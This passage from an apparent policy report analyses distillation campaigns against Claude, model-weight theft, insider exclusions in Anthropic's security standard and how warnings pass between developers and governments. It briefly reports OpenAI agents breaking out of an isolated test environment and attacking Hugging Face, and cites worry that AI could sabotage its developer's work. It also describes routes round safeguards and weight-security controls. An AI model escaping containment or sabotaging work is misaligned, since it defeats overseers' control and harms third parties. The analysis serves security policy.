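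With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. New customers lose some flexibility, because honest programmers sometimes edit a long conversation to correct an instruction or save money. Limiting how much a new account can use would be more disruptive, because a start-up whose product became popular in its first week would reach the limit when it most needed the model.

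More troublingly, the US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, or move the copiers to weaker models without telling them. A copier who doesn't notice may train on bad data for months, which could hurt the copier far more than a ban would. But the agencies acknowledge that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

An honest customer is less likely to run those checks. Suppose that 5,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The developer would secretly give worse answers to 4,500 copiers and almost 10,000 honest accounts. Customers who lose their accounts can at least complain, but those who get worse answers may rely on them. If the practice became known, other customers would have reason to wonder about their answers too. Developers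 should therefore secretly worsen answers only in cases that investigators have confirmed, even though this means acting later.

### Zhipu's move away from Fable

Zhipu's case suggests that a strong safeguard can stop a company from copying one model but push it towards another. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to collect answers to hacking exercises from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Fable has stronger protection against cyber misuse than Anthropic's older models. This protection spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable.

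Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic says they did so specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. They used the other developer's model to solve the exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its solutions.

Anthropic's safeguard stopped Zhipu from getting the answers it wanted from Fable. If Anthropic had looked only at Fable's traffic, the safeguard would have seemed completely successful. But Zhipu may have got equally useful answers elsewhere, so the case doesn't show that the safeguard reduced what Zhipu learned about hacking.

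To prevent the same move among its own models, Anthropic would have to protect its older models as strictly as Fable. That would probably mean more refusals for security professionals who use Opus 4.6 for legitimate work, and it still wouldn't affect the other developer's model.

When Anthropic released a better model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copiers apparently weigh how much they can learn from each model against how hard it is to copy, and switch quickly when either changes.

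Anthropic's account of Zhipu makes its newest product look good and a competitor look careless, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence about the employees' motives. Fable's protection is also far from complete if US agencies are right that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report doesn't include that allegation and describes the campaigns it attributed to Chinese labs as aimed at Opus-class models. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot extracted skills other than hacking, which the safeguards that frustrated Zhipu were designed to prevent.

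### Can outsiders trust the attribution?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to act against them. In its June letter, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs for distillation and to close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips. It has also argued that copying partly explains China's fast progress, which would mean that export controls on chips work better than they appear to. Anthropic would benefit if people believed this, so its claims need independent evidence.

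In February, Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. These are good reasons to suspect the labs, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records.

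The attribution is less convincing where Anthropic infers a motive. Anthropic says that MiniMax secretly owns a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. The secret ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models, since any reseller in China might specialise in American models, which its customers can't buy directly.

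The volumes are also less certain than the identities. Several labs can share a proxy network, so investigators may assign some traffic to the wrong lab. Not every exchange becomes training data, either. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its research systems, and Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers it passed to its customers. The 151 million exchanges are best read as Anthropic's estimate of Alibaba's total use of Claude.

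On 8 September, the US agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity. This adds weight to the developers' claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core" of the companies' development, but neither can establish this.

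The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its article republished by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba also hadn't responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for its June article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who said the allegations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

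China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply to the American accusations, calling them baseless and describing distillation as a neutral method that AI companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. None of these points addresses the fake accounts, the most specific part of the accusations.

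Judging by the public evidence, the named labs probably used Claude covertly on a large scale. Three American developers have reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic has described in detail how it identified the labs. The exact counts are less certain, and claims about how much the labs' models improved are less certain still.

### Is distillation theft?

American officials and companies often call unauthorised distillation theft. Google described the copying of Gemini as effectively "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's wording was more careful and left open the possibility that some distillation isn't theft. He threatened sanctions when covert campaigns "cross the line into IP theft", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

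One argument against calling this copying theft is that the copier takes only answers that the developer sent and may have been paid for. Using those answers to train a rival breaks the developer's terms of use, but people don't usually call a broken contract theft. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US to punish companies that do this under a trade secrets law, concede that treating the collected answers as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

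Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing it for over $3 billion, alleging that it copied more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic argues that its training on lyrics is fair use. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and got no response before publication.

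A developer spends heavily on research to produce good answers, and a rival that trains on those answers can undercut its prices without paying for the research. Many writers and musicians make almost the same complaint about AI developers, so the charge of hypocrisy is fair. The developers could answer that an author's book and a competitor's model are different things, and that the copiers used fraud. The charge also doesn't excuse the Chinese companies from terms they agreed to when they opened their accounts.

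Some of the conduct is clearly theft. Anthropic says the proxy networks used credit cards and API keys stolen from people and companies with no part in the dispute. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek may also be victims. The two labs allegedly sent these customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and some of the requests contained working passwords and confidential company documents.

If distillation is only a breach of contract, a developer whose bans fail has to sue, and a court order may be hard to enforce against a company in China. The proxy services may be easier to reach, and Wildeford and Bearman recommend suing them. If the US government treats distillation as theft of trade secrets, it can impose sanctions on the labs and the services that supply them.

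## What have developers done with warnings about stolen weights and secrets?

Bans can interrupt attempts to copy a model through its API, but they don't stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model. The developer can't take the weights back, so it needs to act before the theft is complete.

RAND, an American research organisation, gave developers a detailed strategic warning in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report explained how someone could steal a model, who could do it, and what a developer would have to build to stop them.

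### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. Many are mundane, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or finding a second, less secure copy of the weights. Others involve bribery, a spy who applies for a job, or an armed break-in. The tools can be inexpensive, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

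An attacker needs only one route, so the developer has to defend all of them. As an illustration, if an attacker tried all 38 routes and had an independent 5 per cent chance with each, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86 per cent. If the developer completely closed half the routes, the attacker would still have a 62 per cent chance of success.

RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand.

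| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
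| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 routes are probably usable by states but not by criminals, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

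The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels, but some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How far developers have got

Developers don't publicly state which security level (SL) they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the specialist Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4.

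In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard in place. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard should protect weights against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. ASL-3 is therefore roughly comparable to RAND's SL3 and well short of SL4.

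In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. One of them, two-party control, requires any employee who needs the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, which was within the range of roughly 5 to 10 per cent set out in its policy.

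Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic does promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

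Anthropic says it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that are "difficult for one company to achieve alone". RAND's report supports this argument better for SL5 than for SL4, which RAND described as costly and disruptive but did not describe as impossible.

### Why strong security takes years

A developer can ban an account in seconds, but to reach the higher security levels it has to change how its data centres and staff work. Engineers on an isolated network, for example, can't look something up online or install a new tool without bringing it in through a checkpoint. Some of the equipment needed for SL5 also didn't exist in 2024. RAND recommended developing devices that would let a model serve customers while keeping its weights secure.

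Anthropic has delayed its planning for isolated networks. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in April the company aimed to list the networks' components and estimate their costs by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

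By October, the outlook had improved. Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security. The prototypes were mainly meant to measure how much productivity the company would lose, so they don't yet protect its main models.

The roadmap's deadlines are also uncomfortably late. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly do the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. It aims to broadly improve its security by 1 July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such AI arrives, but by its own dates, its models could become much more valuable to thieves months before the new defences are ready.

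Another of Anthropic's measures could give defenders more time during a theft. It has begun to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slower connection makes them slower to steal:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy an invented model of 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
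| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |

At the fastest rate, the thief would probably finish before anyone read the alert, but at the slowest rate the security team would have more than two weeks to notice the traffic and cut it off.

But a popular model that writes a trillion tokens a day would send its customers roughly 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the hypothetical model. One low limit on the whole company's outgoing data would shut down the service, so the developer has to set limits for individual machines and learn what each one normally sends. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits could work without harming legitimate use. Anthropic called its own controls "preliminary" in 2025.

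If an intelligence agency warned a developer that a foreign state would try to steal its weights this month, the developer could withdraw employees' access, watch its network more closely and perhaps take a model offline. It couldn't build an isolated data centre in time, so the tactical warning would be most useful to a company that had acted on the strategic warning years earlier.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

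Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. This account comes from two unnamed people cited in a New York Times article, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

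OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or anyone else in law enforcement. They did not see the hack as a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

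The belief that the hacker was a private individual may have been right. The hacker's identity matters for what happens to the stolen details, but how the hacker got in matters more for the next attack, because a foreign intelligence service could probably use any weakness that a private individual could find.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent a strategic warning to OpenAI's board, which had the most authority to act. He argued in the memo that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

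His general claim was very probably correct. A year later, RAND concluded that standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It is less obvious what OpenAI should have done about it. Nobody could have made the company safe from China within months, but the board could have asked how the hacker got in and what it would cost to keep out the next one. The Times did not report how the board responded.

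OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company had fired him for leaking other information, and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but the dismissal may have discouraged colleagues from speaking up either way.

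OpenAI strengthened its oversight around the time the story came out. It set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, who also joined the board. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. It's unclear whether the intrusion or the memo influenced any of this.

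The executives' decision also looks more reasonable by the standards of the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. The main danger was what the same weaknesses might allow once models became more powerful.

### Linwei Ding's files

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing Google's trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages of confidential information. He was secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

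The documents Ding took explained how Google designs, builds and operates the data centres that train and run its models, as California Insider reported. He did not steal a model. Such knowledge could help a rival build its own models, and it is hard to protect. RAND concentrated on weights partly because a model's design is much smaller than the weights, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorise it.

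According to the indictment, Ding copied the files from May 2022 to May 2023. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In December 2023, Google noticed a different upload and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google discovered the earlier copying at the end of that month, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

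Google therefore did not notice the copying for about 19 months after the first upload. The December alert was correct, but Google first treated it as a single rule violation by an employee with a plausible excuse. If Google had searched his earlier network activity on the day of the alert, it might have found the rest of the copying about three weeks sooner. But he had already held most of the files for months, so finding out sooner would have done little to protect them.

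The legal response was much quicker. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They later expanded the case to 14 counts and seven categories of secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. After the guilty verdict, the judge allowed him to remain free until sentencing. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each trade secrets count and 15 for each espionage count, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

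The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department called the case the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. The conviction may deter other employees, but the Chinese companies can still use what they learned.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect weights from its own employees. Until then, its ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version that took effect on 14 May excluded all "sophisticated" insiders as well as everyone working for a state. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

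In a footnote, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The word is misleading because it refers to an employee's access, not skill. The standard therefore excludes an unskilled engineer who has such access but covers a skilled hacker in the sales department who doesn't.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its main worry about weapons at this level was that many people with only basic scientific training would get a model without working safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. Second, with AI that could automate research, Anthropic mostly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the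 company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

The first reason is stronger for a jailbreak that spreads quickly than for one that Anthropic can fix. Anthropic can change its classifiers once it knows about a jailbreak, but it can't change a stolen copy of the model. A single employee could also post that copy online for thousands of people to download. Because few employees are capable of stealing the model, a theft is less likely, but it would be no less harmful.

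Critics also objected to the second reason. A model that can do a junior AI researcher's work could help a careless or hostile developer catch up, so its theft could matter a great deal even if sabotage is the greater danger.

They also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences could not stop an employee with access to the weights, they might not stop a criminal who had stolen that employee's login. Two-party control partly answers this objection, because the criminal would also need to fool or compromise a second employee. Anthropic kept that control after changing the standard, so it still had some protection against the excluded insiders.

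The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it could not meet it. They may be right, but the dates alone don't prove it, since Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. Outsiders can't tell because Anthropic hasn't said how many employees the exclusion covered. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision", which would be fair if 10 people had such access but not if 500 did.

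Anthropic knew about the danger when it made this decision. Its policy cites RAND's report, in which experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, which allowed outsiders to criticise them. But it reduced the level of protection it had promised the public just before the promise took effect.

The exclusion seems to have lasted about nine months. Mowshowitz reads the February 2026 policy as again requiring protection against insiders, and as recommending that the industry guard even against its own chief executives. Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees.

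### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, and limited access to selected companies. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They were still using it when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April.

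They apparently got in without advanced hacking. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one; Fortune (2026) describes the person as "a third party contractor for Anthropic". The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic usually names such addresses. It had learned this from data that other hackers took from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

The Next Web reported that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access to Mythos. The claim that it never used the model for cyberattacks is less well supported, because it comes from Bloomberg's source and outsiders can't check it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group took the weights. It could use the model, but Anthropic could in principle cut off its access.

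Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, wording that suggests it learned of the problem from Bloomberg. The group also still had access, which Anthropic would presumably have cut off if it had known. Anthropic may instead have noticed earlier and kept watching to learn more, though that would have been risky with such a model. Most likely, outsiders noticed first, up to three weeks after the access began.

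The general danger was well known by then. RAND's catalogue includes vendors with access to sensitive information, and Anthropic had written in 2025 that partners running its models must have security controls equivalent to its own. But apparently nobody at Anthropic or the vendor turned this strategic warning into an alert for unfamiliar users of a restricted model. A list of approved users would have made such an alert fairly precise, because anyone not on the list would have been suspect.

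### Would the public know about stolen weights?

Ding and the intruder at OpenAI took secrets, and the Mythos group used a model without permission. None of them is known to have stolen weights. But RAND reported that the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

People find out about a leak of this kind because anyone can download the model. A government that stole weights would have strong reason to use them in secret, so public cases are a poor guide to how often states succeed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

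If a year passes without news of a theft, developers may have defended their weights well, failed to notice a theft, or noticed one and said nothing. Google failed to notice Ding's copying for 19 months. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion about 15 months after the company told its employees, and only because two people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper.

A simple calculation shows how much reassurance the silence should give. Let *q* be the probability, before any news, that someone steals a leading model's weights in a given year. Let *s* be the probability that such a theft becomes public that year, which is the chance that the developer detects it multiplied by the chance that the news then gets out. After a year without news, the probability that a theft happened is:

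q × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − q × s)

A year without a publicly reported theft is weak evidence that none occurred unless detection and disclosure are both reliable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the probability of a theft in a given year is 10 per cent. If developers detect half of all thefts and a fifth of those become public, only 10 per cent of thefts become public, and a year without a report lowers the probability that a theft occurred from 10 to 9.1 per cent. If developers instead detect 90 per cent of thefts and 90 per cent of those become public, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

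Developers can improve detection with decoys. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that no employee has a reason to open. An alert from such a file would be much less likely to be a false alarm than one from a violence classifier, because almost no innocent behaviour would set it off. The decoy would still miss a thief who knew which file was real. The public would hear of the theft only if the developer reported it or someone inside talked. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law treat the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident".

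## How do warnings pass between developers and governments?

The developer that first notices an attack often has only part of the evidence. A reseller may be using fake accounts to access several companies' models, and an intelligence agency may already be watching the foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a developer's weights. Most of the warnings that could help bring this evidence together are voluntary, and the people who could give them often have legal or security reasons not to.

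### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
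- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

These categories suit attacks on models better than ordinary misuse. The Forum says the sharing is "narrowly scoped" to key risks to national security and public safety, so a warning about a scam network or someone planning a shooting would probably fall outside the agreement. Developers also exchange tips about ordinary misuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Kenyan network that posted fake grassroots tweets, but the agreement doesn't seem to cover this.

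Only members can take part. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and notes that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and all smaller companies are not members. A start-up with two investigators probably needs other companies' warnings more than Google does.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and hacking questions that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum planned a trial with developers outside its membership.

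The update doesn't give the number of warnings or describe any case in which one company's warning led another to ban an attacker or fix a safeguard. It therefore shows that members have a working channel, but not that the channel has stopped anyone. The Forum could provide better evidence without exposing secrets by publishing how many warnings members sent, how many led to a protective measure, and how quickly.

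Sharing warnings could in principle help a great deal. Suppose a reseller opens accounts with five developers, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching it in a given month. If the first developer to catch it warns the others, the chance that all five learn about the reseller that month is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, and all of them act on each other's warnings, that company has almost a 5 per cent chance of losing all five suppliers at once. A developer should therefore check its own records before banning anyone because of a competitor's warning.

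### What members shared about distillation

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The sources also said the companies were unsure how much they could legally share, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

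The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security quotes him as saying they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". He was speaking more than three months after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had publicly described copying campaigns, and during Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude.

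The two accounts are compatible if members told each other how to spot copiers but did not discuss what to do about them. Sharing detection methods would still be useful, since each company can ban the copiers it finds. But copiers can move between developers, so a company acting alone may drive them to a competitor, as Anthropic's safeguards apparently did with Zhipu.

### What Washington tells developers

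On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of US government departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. The administration promises in it to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It also promises to help companies coordinate their defences and to develop best practices with them.

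Warnings that detailed would be tactical, meaning a developer could use them immediately. But NSTM-4 is a policy statement, so a developer can't insist on receiving them. NSTM-4 also came two months after Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The government could help most by telling developers what they can't see in their own traffic, such as which answers a lab used for training or which reseller it plans to use next.

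A second memorandum followed in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These may include threat intelligence, joint security research and help with vetting staff. Vetting could reveal a foreign connection that an employer cannot find, though it wouldn't necessarily have stopped someone like Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's files after he was hired.

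Security agencies also publish advisories that any company can read, including those outside the Forum, but these tend to come late. The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advice on distillation in September, more than six months after the developers' first detailed accusations. In October, CISA and the NSA led voluntary guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). By then, OpenAI's agents had broken out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

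The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre, partly to counter distillation. The government has since opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which has a different purpose. AI developers, banks, utilities and other companies can use it to report software flaws that AI has found. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes them to people who can fix the flaws. This can prevent attacks, but it isn't designed to warn a developer that a particular customer is a spy.

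A developer may also have trouble finding the right official. The Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, run Gold Eagle. NSPM-11 assigns the work of protecting models to a different group that includes the NSA and the Energy Department. CISA is missing from the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that this could hinder its work with infrastructure companies.

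Some policy experts want the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to federal services and tools. It would also give developers an obvious agency to contact first.

### How secrecy makes a warning less useful

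Suppose an American intelligence agency intercepts a foreign intelligence service's messages and learns that the service has recruited a technician who repairs servers for an AI developer. The technician will try to copy the company's model weights on 14 March. The warning could lose most of its detail before anyone at the developer can act on it.

| Version of this invented warning | Who can read it | What it says | What the developer can do |
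|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | A small group inside the government | The technician's name, the data centre, the date and the intercepted messages | Nothing, because it never sees the report |
| Classified briefing | Two executives with security clearances | A foreign service has recruited someone with access to a data centre | Restrict access at every site without telling staff why |
| Public advisory | Everyone | Foreign services may recruit suppliers' employees | Review its general precautions |

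The agency has a good reason to leave out the name and date. If the developer suddenly bars one technician on 13 March, the foreign service may guess that someone is reading its messages and change how it communicates. The agency would then lose a source that might have revealed many later attacks. But without those details, the tactical warning becomes a strategic one that foreign services recruit insiders, which the developer probably already knew.

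Security clearances can also keep a warning from the engineers best able to use it, who know which logs to search. Executives who receive a classified briefing can't repeat it to anyone without a clearance. Getting one can take many months, and in the United States normally only citizens are eligible. AI developers employ many foreign researchers and engineers, so the person who best understands a system may not be allowed to hear about the threat to it.

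An agency can avoid some of this by giving the developer a single clue, such as an internet address, without explaining how it got the clue. An investigator at the company can then search its records within minutes, but she can't judge how reliable the clue is or what else to look for. If the address belongs to a proxy service with thousands of customers, she may ban many harmless people.

The agency could instead prepare a version of the warning that the developer may use freely if the danger becomes urgent. In the example, it might release the technician's name on 13 March and accept the risk of losing its source. That decision is easier if the agency understands how much damage stolen weights could do, so developers also need to keep officials informed.

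### What developers must tell governments

Developers often warn governments voluntarily. For example, Anthropic told government authorities about the covert-access platform behind the chikungunya application. In her Senate testimony, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recommended more sharing of threat intelligence. Toner (2026) also said that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments understand AI's risks.

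A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily report copying. Some other rules require reporting, but only for a narrow set of incidents.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents": death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
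| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a definition close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
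| Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 | Use of a high-impact system that causes material harm or is likely to | As soon as feasible | The responsible minister |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that causes neither, such as a spy copying a model, would not trigger a report on that ground. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would close this gap by counting any unauthorised removal of weights.

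Most of the other cases in which someone took something from a developer would also fall outside California's definition. Ding, the 2023 intruder at OpenAI and the unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview are not known to have taken weights or hurt anyone, and distillation doesn't require stealing weights. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more broadly, so it might apply to the OpenAI and Mythos intrusions, but it doesn't fit ordinary distillation well either.

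The Claude-assisted espionage campaign of 2025 would probably have qualified under the EU code if its intrusions were serious enough. California's threshold for misuse is much higher, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of the hacking cases Anthropic has published is known to have caused that much harm.

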